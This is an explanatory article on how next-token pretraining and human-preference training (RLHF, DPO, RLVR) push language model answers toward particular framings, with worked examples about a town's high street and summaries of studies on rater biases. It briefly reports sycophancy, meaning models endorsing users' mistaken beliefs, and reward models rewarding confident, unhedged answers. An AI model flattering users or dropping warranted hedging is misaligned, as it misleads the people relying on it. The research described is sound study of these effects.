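# How next-token training and human feedback bias what language models say

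## What a directional bias is and how language models are trained

A language model has a directional bias when its outputs shift systematically toward one idea, view or framing, relative to a stated baseline, and nothing in the question justifies the shift. Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, first learn by predicting text. In most assistants, a later stage of training rewards answers that people prefer, or that a model predicts people would prefer. Either stage can produce a shift that nobody chose.

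Suppose a town council wants ideas for reviving its high street. An officer asks an assistant the same one-line question 200 times, each time in a new conversation, and sorts the answers by framing, meaning which aspects of the issue they present, in what words and from whose standpoint. Of the 200 answers, 160 treat the high street as a place short of visitors and propose markets, festivals, murals and pop-up shops. Another 24 start from rents and business taxes, and 16 from turning empty shops into homes.

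Some of the variation among these answers is random error. One answer misnames a grant scheme and another leaves out parking, but such mistakes have no common direction and cancel out across all the answers. Most of the answers centre on visitors, and this tendency does not cancel out, since another 200 runs would give roughly the same share. If that share is too high by some standard, the answers have a directional bias.

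Narrowing is a loss of variety among a model's answers to the same prompt, and it can occur with or without such a shift. The 160 answers might contain sixty different schemes that all involve drawing a crowd, which would show a strong lean in framing but plenty of variety in ideas. A model might also return the same paragraph every time, divided equally among visitors, rents and homes, which would show almost no variety and no lean among the three framings. The literature calls strong cases of narrowing "mode collapse".

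The developer may also have wanted the answers to come out this way. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, use "default behavior" for what a model produces when a neutrally worded prompt gives no perspective and no earlier conversation. They accept that a narrow default can be a useful fallback, so long as users can override it. Their example is an assistant that suggests a recipe with animal products until it is told that the user is vegan. If the council officer adds "answer from the landlords' side" and the model does so, it is steerable, whatever its default. To find out whether the developer intended that default, the officer needs the developer's own documents, because the 200 answers alone don't show it.

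### Bias relative to what

Whether 80 per cent is high or low depends on the baseline. One possible baseline is the text the model learned from. If 80 per cent of the writing about failing high streets in that text concerns footfall and events, a model that writes in the same proportion shows no bias on this baseline. But the developer selects that text. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure under the EU's AI Act, reports more than 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of multilingual text with "strong English coverage", which the company filtered for quality and safety. Part of the training data is synthetic, and OpenAI's earlier models GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 wrote some of it, so any bias in those models may already be in the baseline.

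Another standard of comparison is the share of people in a human population who would frame the matter this way if asked. The result depends mostly on which population we choose. Residents, shopkeepers and town planners may well divide differently, so a model can match one group but not the others.

An even split needs no survey, and it suits disputes with two recognised sides. On an open question, it depends on how the options are divided. With three framings, the even share for visitors is 33 per cent. If the officer splits that framing into "events" and "better shopfronts", there are four framings, and those two together get 50 per cent. An even split also gives weak proposals the same share as strong ones.

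The remaining candidate is the developer's written policy. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI calls its *Model Spec* (2025) its "formal framework for model behavior". The spec contains defaults that users or developers can override, and OpenAI concedes that these will not suit every user and context. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by thezvi, lists "Assume an objective point of view" among the user-level defaults in the February 2025 version. In *Claude's constitution*, Anthropic sets out the values and behaviour it intends for its Claude models, and adds that Claude's actual behaviour might not always live up to them. When Anthropic published a new version in January 2026, it argued that publication lets people tell intended behaviour from unintended. That works best where the policy is specific, and a default of objectivity does not specify how many framings a short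 answer to a council officer should contain.

The same set of answers can match the training text but be 47 percentage points away from an even three-way split and, if half the town's residents would start from visitors, 30 points away from the residents' share. Two researchers who disagree about whether a model is biased may simply have picked different baselines. They also have to consider what the model was asked. If the officer had asked for a summer events programme, 200 answers about events would not show bias on any of the four baselines.

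### Tokens, sampling and the base model

Given the tokens so far, a language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. After the words "The high street needs more", it might put 0.6 on "visitors", 0.3 on "homes" and 0.1 on "parking" (a real vocabulary has many thousands of entries, most of them with a probability near zero). To write, the program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation. This drawing is called sampling, and it is the reason the officer gets different answers to the same question. The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it:

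π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

The symbol π stands for the model's distribution over answers, which the technical literature calls its policy.

A setting called temperature, T, controls how often the program draws less likely tokens. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. At T = 1 nothing changes. At T = 0.5 the three words get probabilities of about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and at T = 2 about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. As T approaches zero, the program picks the most likely token every time. Temperature therefore changes how much the answers vary but not how the candidates for the next token are ranked, so no setting makes "homes" more likely than "visitors".

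The probabilities come from pretraining. The developer runs the model over an enormous body of text and adjusts its weights, the numbers inside the network, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Formally, training minimises the average of −log π(actual next token). The result is a base model, which is not yet an assistant. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on post-training, notes that a base model continues the user's text instead of answering it. Given the council's question, a base model might continue with four more questions, as if the page were a questionnaire.

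### Post-training

All training after the base model is called post-training, and it usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The developer collects prompts paired with good answers and continues next-token training on the answers. The mathematics is the same as before, but the text now consists of examples to imitate. Dierking and colleagues note that if each prompt has a single target answer and nothing limits the model's flexibility, the loss is lowest when the model gives that answer probability one. If an example presents the high street as a visitor problem, that counts as the correct answer, and giving probability to a different, equally good answer does not lower the loss.

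The next step is to collect comparisons. Raters see a prompt with two answers, often both from the model under training, and pick the one they prefer. Comparing is easier than composing a model answer, and it allows judgements on qualities that are hard to spell out. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), these comparisons go into a reward model, usually a language model with its output layer changed so that it gives each answer a single number, r. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model:

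P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

The sigmoid function σ turns any difference in score into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, a lead of 1 gives about 0.73, and a lead of 2 gives about 0.88. Because only the difference matters, adding ten points to the score of every answer to a prompt doesn't change the probabilities. Training adjusts r to make the raters' choices as probable as possible under the formula.

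*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026), a study of models that endorse users' mistaken beliefs, treats P as the probability that a population prefers A to B. If raters choose the visitor framing over the rents framing 55 per cent of the time, the formula gives a difference in reward of about 0.2. The result is the same whether every rater was close to indifferent or 55 per cent firmly preferred one framing and 45 per cent firmly preferred the other. The reward gap for a feature is the difference in average reward between answers that have it and answers that lack it.

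The developer then optimises the language model against the reward model by reinforcement learning, a form of training in which the model produces outputs, receives scores and shifts its probabilities toward outputs that score well. Left to itself, this process would chase high scores into text that the reward model never saw in training and may misjudge. The objective therefore contains a penalty for moving away from the starting point:

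maximise over π: average of r(x, y) − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π_base)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is the average of log(π(y | x) / π_base(y | x)) over answers drawn from the new model, and it is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities. If the starting model divides its answers evenly between two framings and the trained model divides them 80 to 20, the divergence is about 0.19; at 99 to 1 it is about 0.64. The subscript "base" refers to the model that optimisation starts from, which has normally already been through supervised fine-tuning.

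The number β sets the optimisation pressure. A larger β gives reward more weight relative to the penalty, so the trained model can move further from the starting model. Dierking et al. and Shapira et al. use this convention, but many other papers write β for the multiplier on the penalty itself, where a larger value means less pressure. The best possible policy can be written exactly: multiply each answer's starting probability by e^(βr), then rescale the results. Developers commonly approximate it with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that samples answers, scores them and updates the weights.

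Direct preference optimisation (DPO) aims at the same objective without a separate reward model. It rests on the observation that the exact solution can be read backwards: if a policy is optimal for some reward, then the reward follows from how far the policy has raised or lowered each answer's probability. Put into the Bradley–Terry formula, this gives

P(A preferred to B) = σ((1/β) · [log(π(A) / π_base(A)) − log(π(B) / π_base(B))])

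and the developer trains π directly to make the recorded choices probable. Training thus raises the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, each measured against its starting probability. As *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, points out, DPO generates no fresh answers during training, which saves much of the computation that PPO needs. The raters' preferences enter all the same, since the data are the same comparisons.

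In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program replaces the rater and checks whether a mathematical answer matches the key or a piece of code passes its tests. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a common algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). GRPO samples several answers to the same prompt, normalises their rewards within the group and makes the better ones more likely. Developers use RLVR to teach models to write a chain of thought, the reasoning text that precedes the final answer.

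Shapira and colleagues distinguish rewards given by a program that checks answers from rewards learned from human preferences. If a checker systematically favours wrong answers, someone specified it badly. A learned reward is supposed to represent what people prefer, so a systematic bias in it reflects the people and feedback it was learned from. No program can check a plan for a high street. Training on checkable answers may still affect what a model writes about such a plan, but only indirectly, through habits learned on other tasks.

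### What current assistants use

Recent documents from the large developers confirm most of these steps but give little detail. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) lists instruction-tuning data, reinforcement learning data and human-preference data, and names supervised fine-tuning and "reinforcement learning from human and critic feedback". It also mentions reinforcement learning that uses multi-step reasoning and theorem-proving data. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) lists the same three kinds of post-training data for the whole Gemini 3 Pro family, up to Gemini 3.5 Flash.

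Anthropic reports "prompts and preference data used during reinforcement learning" for Claude Opus 5 in its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026). Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 says that the company engages workers through data platforms for "preference selection", among other tasks, and that post-training aims at the values in the constitution. The preferences need not all come from people. In an earlier account of its methods, Anthropic described a reinforcement learning phase in which AI feedback based on written principles replaced human feedback.

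OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes reinforcement learning that teaches the model to produce a long chain of thought before it responds. The card's training section doesn't mention human comparisons, but it is only three paragraphs long, so the omission is weak evidence that OpenAI didn't use them. OpenAI reports in its data summary for the same model that it may train on people's interactions with products such as ChatGPT, if their settings allow it, and that it worked with experienced professionals to create examples of real-world knowledge work.

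None of the three companies names its algorithm in these descriptions of training or states how much weight it gives human preferences relative to checkable rewards, so an outsider cannot trace a bias in one of their assistants to a particular stage from the documents alone. Open training recipes allow closer study. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes one that begins with supervised fine-tuning, followed by DPO and then reinforcement learning on checkable answers. The last stage uses two sets of mathematics problems and a set of prompts for which a program can check whether the response followed the instructions.

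## What next-token prediction makes a model favour

The average of −log π(actual next token), which pretraining minimises, is the cross-entropy loss. Written out, it is

L(π) = average over contexts x of [ −Σ p(y | x) · log π(y | x) ], summing over all tokens y

Here p(y | x) is the proportion of cases in which token y follows context x in the text. The loss splits into two parts:

L(π) = average of H(p) + average of KL(p ‖ π)

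The entropy H(p) measures how unpredictable the text itself is, and training cannot change it. Since the KL divergence cannot fall below zero, the loss is lowest when the probability the model gives each token equals how often that token follows the context in the training text. If all the next-token probabilities match, the model also generates whole passages in the same proportions as the training text.

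To the extent that a base model learns its task, it favours what people wrote in texts that resemble the prompt. The training formula has no term for truth or popularity.

### A 70 per cent majority

Suppose that 70 per cent of the training texts about failing high streets use the visitor framing and 30 per cent start from rents, and that a single word determines which framing follows. If the model gives the visitor word probability q, its average loss at that point is −0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q). The loss is 0.69 at q = 0.5 and falls to 0.61 at q = 0.7, then rises to 0.76 at q = 0.9 and 1.39 at q = 0.99. Overconfidence raises the average loss because the large penalty on each minority text outweighs the reduction on the majority.

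An ideal predictor thus learns a probability of 0.7, and at temperature 1 it uses the visitor framing in about 70 of every 100 answers. By the formula in the previous section, lowering the temperature raises that share to 84 per cent at T = 0.5 and 97 per cent at T = 0.25. If the program always picks the most likely word, the share is 100 per cent. The model's probabilities are the same in all these cases, so a setting that the user may never see can turn a moderate lean in the text into a near-total one in the answers.

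Picking the likeliest token doesn't always produce the most common framing, because the program compares tokens rather than framings. Suppose the visitor answers open with seven different words at 10 per cent each, while the rents answers all open with the same word at 30 per cent. The program then produces the rents framing every time, even though the visitor framing accounts for 70 per cent of answers. A stock phrase can be chosen in this way over a more common idea that writers express in many ways. Usually, though, the majority framing also has the likeliest wording, and the program produces it nearly every time.

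### What people write, and who writes it

A model that matched its training text perfectly would still not match the world, because people write about what seems worth mentioning. A local paper reports that one shop has closed, but not that forty others are open as usual. This is reporting bias, a difference between how often people mention something and how often it happens. When a base model continues a story about a high street, shops will probably close more often in its text than in reality, because predicting closures at that higher rate lowers its training loss.

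The amount of text expressing a view is also a poor measure of how many people hold it. If a consultancy publishes 300 reports on festivals and a landlords' association publishes two, the model trains on 300 reports from one and two from the other, however many people agree with each. Languages are also unevenly represented. OpenAI describes its training text as having "strong English coverage" but doesn't give each language's share. A council in Wales that asks its question in English will presumably get an answer that reflects the proportions of views in English-language writing, much of it about towns in other countries. Two base models trained on different collections of text may also differ in their values.

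*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that the probability of a continuation implicitly depends on the values that guided the people who wrote the training texts. On this account, a model's proposed solutions mix knowledge with values. For example, people who write reports recommending street markets usually assume that a busy street is a good street. A model that learns to continue such reports learns the assumption along with the recommendation.

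These preferences can be slight at each word. *BOW* (2025), a paper on training models to reason about the next word, gives the example of a text cut off after "Mary is a". The next word in the source is "nurse", which the base model already slightly favours over "doctor". *BOW* warns that rewarding reasoning that arrives at the observed word can turn such a mild preference into a confident rationale.

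What a base model favours depends on the prompt, because the model predicts a continuation y from p(y | x), where x is the prompt. A question about high streets written like a council paper draws on the writing of council officers and consultants, and rewording it as an angry letter changes whose writing the model draws on. The model therefore has no single opinion about high streets, and its lean varies with the kind of text it is continuing.

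### How an opening commits the rest

Once the program has sampled an opening sentence, it does not go back and replace it, so that sentence is part of the context for everything that follows. Suppose the answer begins "Town centres live on footfall", and 95 per cent of texts with such an opening go on to propose ways of attracting visitors. The model now gives the visitor framing a probability of 95 per cent, up from 70 per cent before the first word.

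For an ideal predictor, this commitment leaves the overall shares across many answers at 70 per cent visitors and 30 per cent rents, but most answers are almost entirely about visitors and the rest almost entirely about rents. The same shares could also come from answers that each gave 30 per cent of their paragraphs to rents. Someone who asks once sees one framing and gets no sign that the other exists.

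Human authors have usually made up their minds before they write the first sentence, so the later paragraphs in training text tend to support the opening. A model that reproduces this pattern will also give reasons for its opening, even if that opening was sampled at random.

*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) divides long, checkable answers into separate items and finds that a model is less likely to get an item right when more of the earlier items are wrong. The pattern appears in most of the tasks, with and without a prompt to reason step by step, and in both reasoning and ordinary models. Code is an exception, where earlier mistakes have less effect on later items. Part of the correlation may reflect difficulty, since a prompt that causes early errors will often cause late ones too.

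### Embers of autoregression

If prediction makes a model favour likely text, the model should make more mistakes when the right answer is an unlikely piece of text. McCoy, Yao and colleagues, in *Embers of autoregression*, tested this idea in work that they first posted in 2023 and published in the journal *PNAS* in 2024. ("Autoregression" is another name for next-token prediction.) They start from the task that shaped the system. A predictor looks for the output with the highest P(output | input), and by Bayes' rule this is proportional to

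P(input | output) · P(output)

where P(output) is the probability of the output as a piece of text, whatever the input. In a task with one right answer, such as decoding a cipher, P(input | output) should be zero for every other answer, and P(output) should not matter. But a trained network's estimates are never perfect. Several candidates keep some likelihood, and the more common ones gain an advantage.

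Suppose a coded word stands for "chanted", and the network's imperfect decoding gives "chanted" a likelihood of 0.9 and "changed" a likelihood of 0.05. If "changed" is fifty times as probable in that sentence, multiplying each likelihood by the word's relative probability gives 0.9 for "chanted" and 2.5 for "changed", so the network chooses the wrong word. GPT-4 made this mistake with a coded sentence about names that "were chanted for security reasons". When researchers swapped one word in a sentence for an unlikely one, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 decoded it as the more ordinary sentence more often than the correct one.

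The main experiments covered five models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0) and eleven tasks. Most of the tasks can be solved by a simple procedure that works for any words. To vary the probability of the right answer, the researchers used sentences from a news service, versions with some words replaced by unlikely but grammatical ones, and shuffled copies of those versions, which were the least likely. When GPT-4 decoded rot-13, a cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places, it got 51 per cent right if the answer was a likely sentence and 13 per cent if it was an unlikely string of words. For reversing a list of words, the figures were 97 and 53 per cent. For swapping each "a" or "the" with the word before it, accuracy fell from 83 per cent on likely answers to 2 per cent on unlikely ones.

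GPT-4's accuracy also depended on how common the task was. Internet forums use rot-13, a shift of 13 letters, to hide spoilers, and shifts of 1 and 3 are also common in online text. GPT-4 scored at least 50 per cent on these three shifts and below 3 per cent on all the others, although the same method solves them all. Given a message with a shift of 10, it once answered "To be or not to be". McCoy and colleagues expected errors like this, because when a model can decode little of the input, its answer is close to a random sample of common text.

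That case is closest to the council officer's question. Thousands of answers fit an open question about equally well, so P(input | output) hardly separates them, and the model's choice depends mostly on P(output). This is an inference from the argument, not a result of the experiments, which used tasks with right answers so that errors would be visible.

The researchers claim only that some tasks and answers are harder for language models than others. Step-by-step prompting raised GPT-4's accuracy on ciphers but did not remove the pattern. Their evidence also does not isolate next-token prediction as the cause, because the models had also been through instruction tuning. The argument for attributing the pattern to pretraining is that pretraining is much the longer part of training. The researchers concede that any system that models text would probably be sensitive to the probability of the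 output.

### Reasoning models and newer tests

All five models are now long out of date. The same researchers soon tested o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained by reinforcement learning to write a chain of thought. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) found that its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47 per cent for the least likely answers to 92 per cent for the most likely. The model also tended to use more reasoning tokens on the unlikely ones.

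The effect of task frequency was much smaller in o1-preview. The model formed acronyms from the second letters of words with 99.9 per cent accuracy, against 100 per cent for first letters, but it used far more tokens for the second-letter task. When the researchers made sorting harder by starting every word with the same letter, the model again did better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order. They suggest that probability could affect the model both when it writes its chain of thought and when it chooses between possible chains, if it rates one as more plausible because its answer looks more like ordinary text.

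Later reasoning models show the second of these fairly directly. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) used ciphers whose solutions were random nonsense words. DeepSeek-R1 decoded the message but repeatedly expressed doubt about its answer because it "does not make sense in English". QwQ-32B expressed the same doubts and ran out of tokens before answering.

Other tests change a familiar problem slightly and check whether the model still gives the old answer. In *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025), the scores of DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini-high often fell by more than 60 per cent on modified versions of well-known problems. Telling the models that the problem was correct as written, in case they had taken the changes for typing errors, recovered some of the loss but not most of it. *MatheMagic* (2025) gave Qwen models examples of altered arithmetic rules, and even a 32-billion-parameter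 model returned the standard answer more often than chance. *ReverseMath* (2026) reverses known problems so that the model must find a different quantity. In one case, a model correctly reached −1, rejected it because a number of feet cannot be negative, and reworked the calculation until it got 20, the answer to the original problem. Such errors were less common on newer benchmarks, which is consistent with familiarity with the old answers being part of the cause.

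*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest recent test. It took 30 riddles from the internet and removed the trick from each by changing a few words. In one original, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because his horse is called Friday. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so there is nothing to explain. Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved 84.9 per cent of the original riddles but only 50.7 per cent of the altered ones. The 100 human participants solved 50.5 per cent of the originals and 80.5 per cent of the altered ones. Of the models' errors on the altered riddles, 90.8 per cent came from answering as if there were still a trick.

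Memory of the training text seems to be part of the reason. Given the first 40 per cent of a real riddle, models could reproduce up to 43 per cent of the riddles almost word for word. When a model had memorised a riddle, its odds of solving that riddle were 43 per cent higher and its odds of solving the altered version were 24 per cent lower. Nearly all riddles online arguably contain a trick, and Fascendini and colleagues accept that expecting one may be a rational inference from the statistics. But they point out that the models still failed to check whether the question in front of them needed a trick. All nine models ran without extended reasoning, so the scores are weak evidence of how the same models would perform with it switched on.

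A strong pull toward probable text is common in models of 2025 and 2026, but some largely avoid it on particular tasks. In *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026) asked systems to transcribe documents in which some words had scrambled letters. The letters were fully legible, so any correction overrode what was on the page. Conventional text-recognition software never restored the original word. Among vision-language models, olmOCR-2-7B restored 58.6 per cent of the scrambled words and Qwen3.5-4B 27.4 per cent, but Gemini 3 Flash restored none. On the altered riddles, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest drop.

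### Reasoning and planning inside a predictor

A next-token predictor can do more than repeat common patterns. A model can complete "17 + 34 =" from memory, but it has to add when a sum appears nowhere in its training data. The loss rewards any computation that improves prediction, and much of what people write comes from reasoning. According to *Think Fast* (2026), leading models can reliably track information through five or six linked steps without writing any reasoning down.

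A model trained to predict one token at a time can still learn to plan ahead. In a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, later positions use the results of computations at earlier positions. Training on a later token therefore also adjusts the earlier computations, so a model can lower its loss by preparing for a word that comes ten tokens later.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic's interpretability researchers described an example of planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave the model the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". Before it began the second line, internal features for possible rhymes such as "rabbit" and "habit" were already active. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line that ended in "habit", and when they inserted "green", it wrote one that led up to "green". This is causal evidence, because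 changing the planned word changed the words leading up to it. However, it covers only short rhymes in a single model, and the method gives only a partial view of the network.

A model that plans ahead can still favour common text, because candidate words such as "rabbit" come from what it learned about likely endings. The rhyme experiments did not test whether models plan the framing of an answer in a similar way. If they do, a model could commit to a framing before it writes the first word, rather than in the opening sentence.

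Dai and Fan (2026) show in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* that a model can track a quantity internally and still fail to report it. They asked 205 models to count identical items. Each model whose limit they could locate counted reliably up to some length and then failed abruptly, often giving round numbers as wrong answers. GPT-4 and its contemporaries had also done best on multiples of ten, though the frequency of round numbers in text is only one possible explanation. In six open models, a simple statistical readout of the early layers matched the running count exactly 69 to 96 per cent of the time within the reliable range. Beyond that range, the early layers still roughly encoded the size of the count, but the models' answers no longer followed it.

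In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) found that three simple measures account for up to 98 per cent of the variance in the probabilities that base models give to words. The measures are how common a word is, how often it follows the few words before it, and how close its meaning is to the context. The largest model tested had 12 billion parameters. Even if the figure held for larger models, they could still be reasoning, because most words in a text are easy to predict and an argument may depend on very few of them.

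### What the objective settles

*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) classifies the argument of *Embers of autoregression* as a computational-level analysis, which describes the problem a system solves rather than the procedure it uses. The loss function likewise determines the distribution a perfect predictor would produce but not the procedure for producing it, since a lookup table and a network that reasons could reach the same loss.

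Real models also do not reach the minimum loss. *Probability Distributions Computed by Autoregressive Transformers* (Yang, Svete and colleagues, 2026) characterises which distributions this kind of network can express at all. Because the loss is an average over tokens, a small error rate barely affects it, even where one error ruins the result. *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (2026) gives the probability of an error-free output of T tokens as roughly (1 − ε)^T, where ε is the chance of an error at each token. At one error in a thousand tokens, a passage of 1,000 tokens is error-free about 37 per cent of the time. Mistakes about rare texts also add little to the average, so a model may represent an unusual framing worse than a common one even before fine-tuning.

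Post-training can change the objective. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025), the task was to tell whether a string of 50 bits contained an odd number of ones, and the training text mixed short answers with long, worked-out ones. Next-token prediction followed by reinforcement learning did better than next-token prediction alone. One explanation is that a predictor writes out the working only about as often as it appears in the training text, even if the working would lead to the right answer. Supervised fine-tuning, another kind of post-training, keeps the next-token loss but can reduce variety in the model's outputs.

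The argument about which way a model leans on an open question holds whether or not the model reasons. A base model could understand town centres perfectly and still propose festivals in 70 per cent of its answers, because its task is to continue text as the people who wrote it would. We cannot tell from the loss alone how a model will answer when the prompt includes rent figures that rule out a shortage of visitors as the cause. If writers in the training text usually take such figures into account, a good predictor should too. Finding out whether a particular model does requires changing the figures and seeing whether the answer changes.

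## What human raters reward besides quality

The raters whose comparisons guide preference training may reward features that don't make an answer better. Suppose raters prefer a bulleted list of markets and festivals to a paragraph about shop rents. The list may be more useful, but its layout or familiar ideas may also have influenced them. A reward model learns only from the recorded choice, which is the same whatever the raters' reasons.

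To separate quality from other features, researchers either look for answers with equal quality ratings or rewrite an answer to change only one feature. The first method can use large existing sets of ratings, but two answers with the same score can still differ in ways the score misses. Rewriting gives tighter control, but it can produce answers that nobody would naturally write.

### Familiar text

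When two answers are equally good, raters may still prefer the one that reads more like text they have seen before. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, which later appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML, call this typicality bias. They write the reward for an answer y to a prompt x as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α · log π_base(y | x) + ε(x)

Here r_true is the answer's real usefulness. The noise term ε(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when raters compare two answers to the same prompt. The log-probability that a base model gives the answer is a proxy for familiarity, because the model learned from an enormous amount of human writing. If α is above zero, familiarity raises an answer's reward independently of its usefulness.

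Zhang and colleagues estimated α using the public dataset described in *HelpSteer* (2023). About 200 contractors in the United States, hired through Scale AI, scored answers for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness scores and tested whether the difference in average log-probability per token predicted which answer the raters had scored as more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07.

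With a weight of 0.57, an answer whose tokens are typically 2.7 times as probable as the other's has about a 64 per cent chance of winning, rather than 50. Few pairs differ by that much, and at a difference of one standard deviation the more predictable answer wins about 59 per cent of the time. When the researchers used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for differences in correctness, the weights fell slightly, to 0.46 and 0.49. These weights apply to the average log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, which is 200 times the average for a 200-token answer. The regression therefore shows the direction of the preference but does not give a value of α for the formula.

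Findings in psychology give reason to expect raters to favour familiar text. People tend to like things more after repeated exposure, and they tend to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. For example, raters can approve a proposal for a street market with little effort because it fits what most of them already believe about town centres, while an equally good proposal to change how the council taxes empty shops takes longer to assess.

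Part of the measured effect may be a reward for clear writing, which is a real quality. A muddled answer is likely to be both less predictable and less helpful, even when its facts are correct. *HelpSteer2* (2024), which describes the successor to the HelpSteer dataset, reports a correlation of 0.63 between coherence and helpfulness in the original HelpSteer ratings.

Length could also contribute, since HelpSteer's raters tended to find longer answers more helpful and tokens become easier to predict as the context grows. In an extreme case, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, scored very short stories without the prompt, and the one-word story "Silence" came out as highly surprising because the model had no context for it. Zhang and colleagues' measure takes the prompt into account, which should remove most of that particular effect. HelpSteer also contains ratings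 for coherence and verbosity, so a regression that included both would show how much of the weight remains.

Zhang and colleagues also checked four other sets of preferences with five base models, using 2,500 pairs from each set. The base models assigned the preferred answer a higher probability in 51.6 to 61.7 per cent of pairs. This is weaker evidence because the comparison does not hold correctness constant, and better answers may simply be more probable. Overall, the results are good evidence that raters favour predictable answers when correctness is equal, but weaker evidence that familiarity is the reason. If familiarity is the reason, optimisation will concentrate a model's outputs on answers that already had a high probability under the base model.

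### Lists, length, jargon and confidence

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested five features of answers, such as list formatting, changing one at a time. A language model rewrote an answer to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. The researchers compared these two rewrites so that both would have any side effects of rewriting. They used 100 pairs for each feature, and the majority of three human judgements decided each pair.

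Reward models trained on Skywork, a widely used public collection of comparisons, scored the version with a list higher in 89.5 per cent of pairs, and people chose it about as often. This preference may be partly sensible, because the questions were one sentence long and lists are easy to scan. But splitting an argument into separate bullets removes the connections between its steps, as when the argument is that rising rents drive out shops, which leaves fewer reasons to visit.

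The same preference appears in ordinary training data. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons from Skywork, raters chose the structured answer 65.5 per cent of the time when only one was structured. They chose the answer with jargon 54.4 per cent of the time when the other had none. If the answers were otherwise alike, these shares correspond to reward differences of about 0.64 and 0.18 under the Bradley–Terry formula.

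Answers that differ in one of these features usually differ in other ways too. When rewriting isolated each feature, people's preference for lists was stronger than in the training data, but their preference for jargon was weaker. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that an isolated feature is easier to notice. The preference for jargon may have weakened because technical terms in ordinary answers tend to come with expert content, whereas the rewriting added only the terms.

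A reward model can favor features that the people it is meant to represent do not. Across the five features, people on average slightly disliked the altered versions, with a correlation of −0.12 between the feature and their choice, compared with +0.36 for a strong reward model. The reward models also preferred wordier versions in 60.1 per cent of pairs, and they disagreed with the human majority on jargon and vague answers more than half the time.

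The reward for length also varies between datasets. The correlation between verbosity and helpfulness is 0.26 in HelpSteer but only 0.06 in HelpSteer2, while the correlation between correctness and helpfulness rises from 0.85 to 0.94. How much raters favor long answers therefore depends on which answers they saw and how the developer collected the ratings.

*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tests AI judges, rather than human raters, for assertiveness bias, which it defines as a preference for answers stated with strong confidence over answers that hedge. It controls for length when selecting answers, because a confident rewrite might otherwise win by being longer. If the evidence on a town's rents is uncertain, hedging is part of a correct answer, and a reward for confidence would train the model to leave the hedging out.

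The same test counts a preference for specific details, such as numbers and complex terms, as a bias. That is harder to accept as a general rule, because a council would usually want the actual rent figures. Bharadwaj and colleagues instead count a preference for vague answers as a bias. Both can be right if preferring details is a bias only when the details do not help answer the question.

All these tests start with features that researchers already suspected. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) instead extracts features automatically from seven datasets. It uses sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break a text's internal representation into separate components. The paper distinguishes the preferences a dataset can measure from those its raters express. If both answers in every pair propose events for the high street, we cannot tell from the comparisons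 whether raters would have preferred an answer about rents.

### "Delve" and other favourite words

Soon after ChatGPT appeared, readers noticed that words such as "delve" and "intricate" were spreading in scientific abstracts. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (Juzek and Ward, 2024) examined several possible causes and found the words far more often in abstracts written by GPT-3.5 than in older scientific abstracts, news text or Wikipedia. This makes it less likely that the model was simply copying word frequencies from its training text, though OpenAI does not publish that text.

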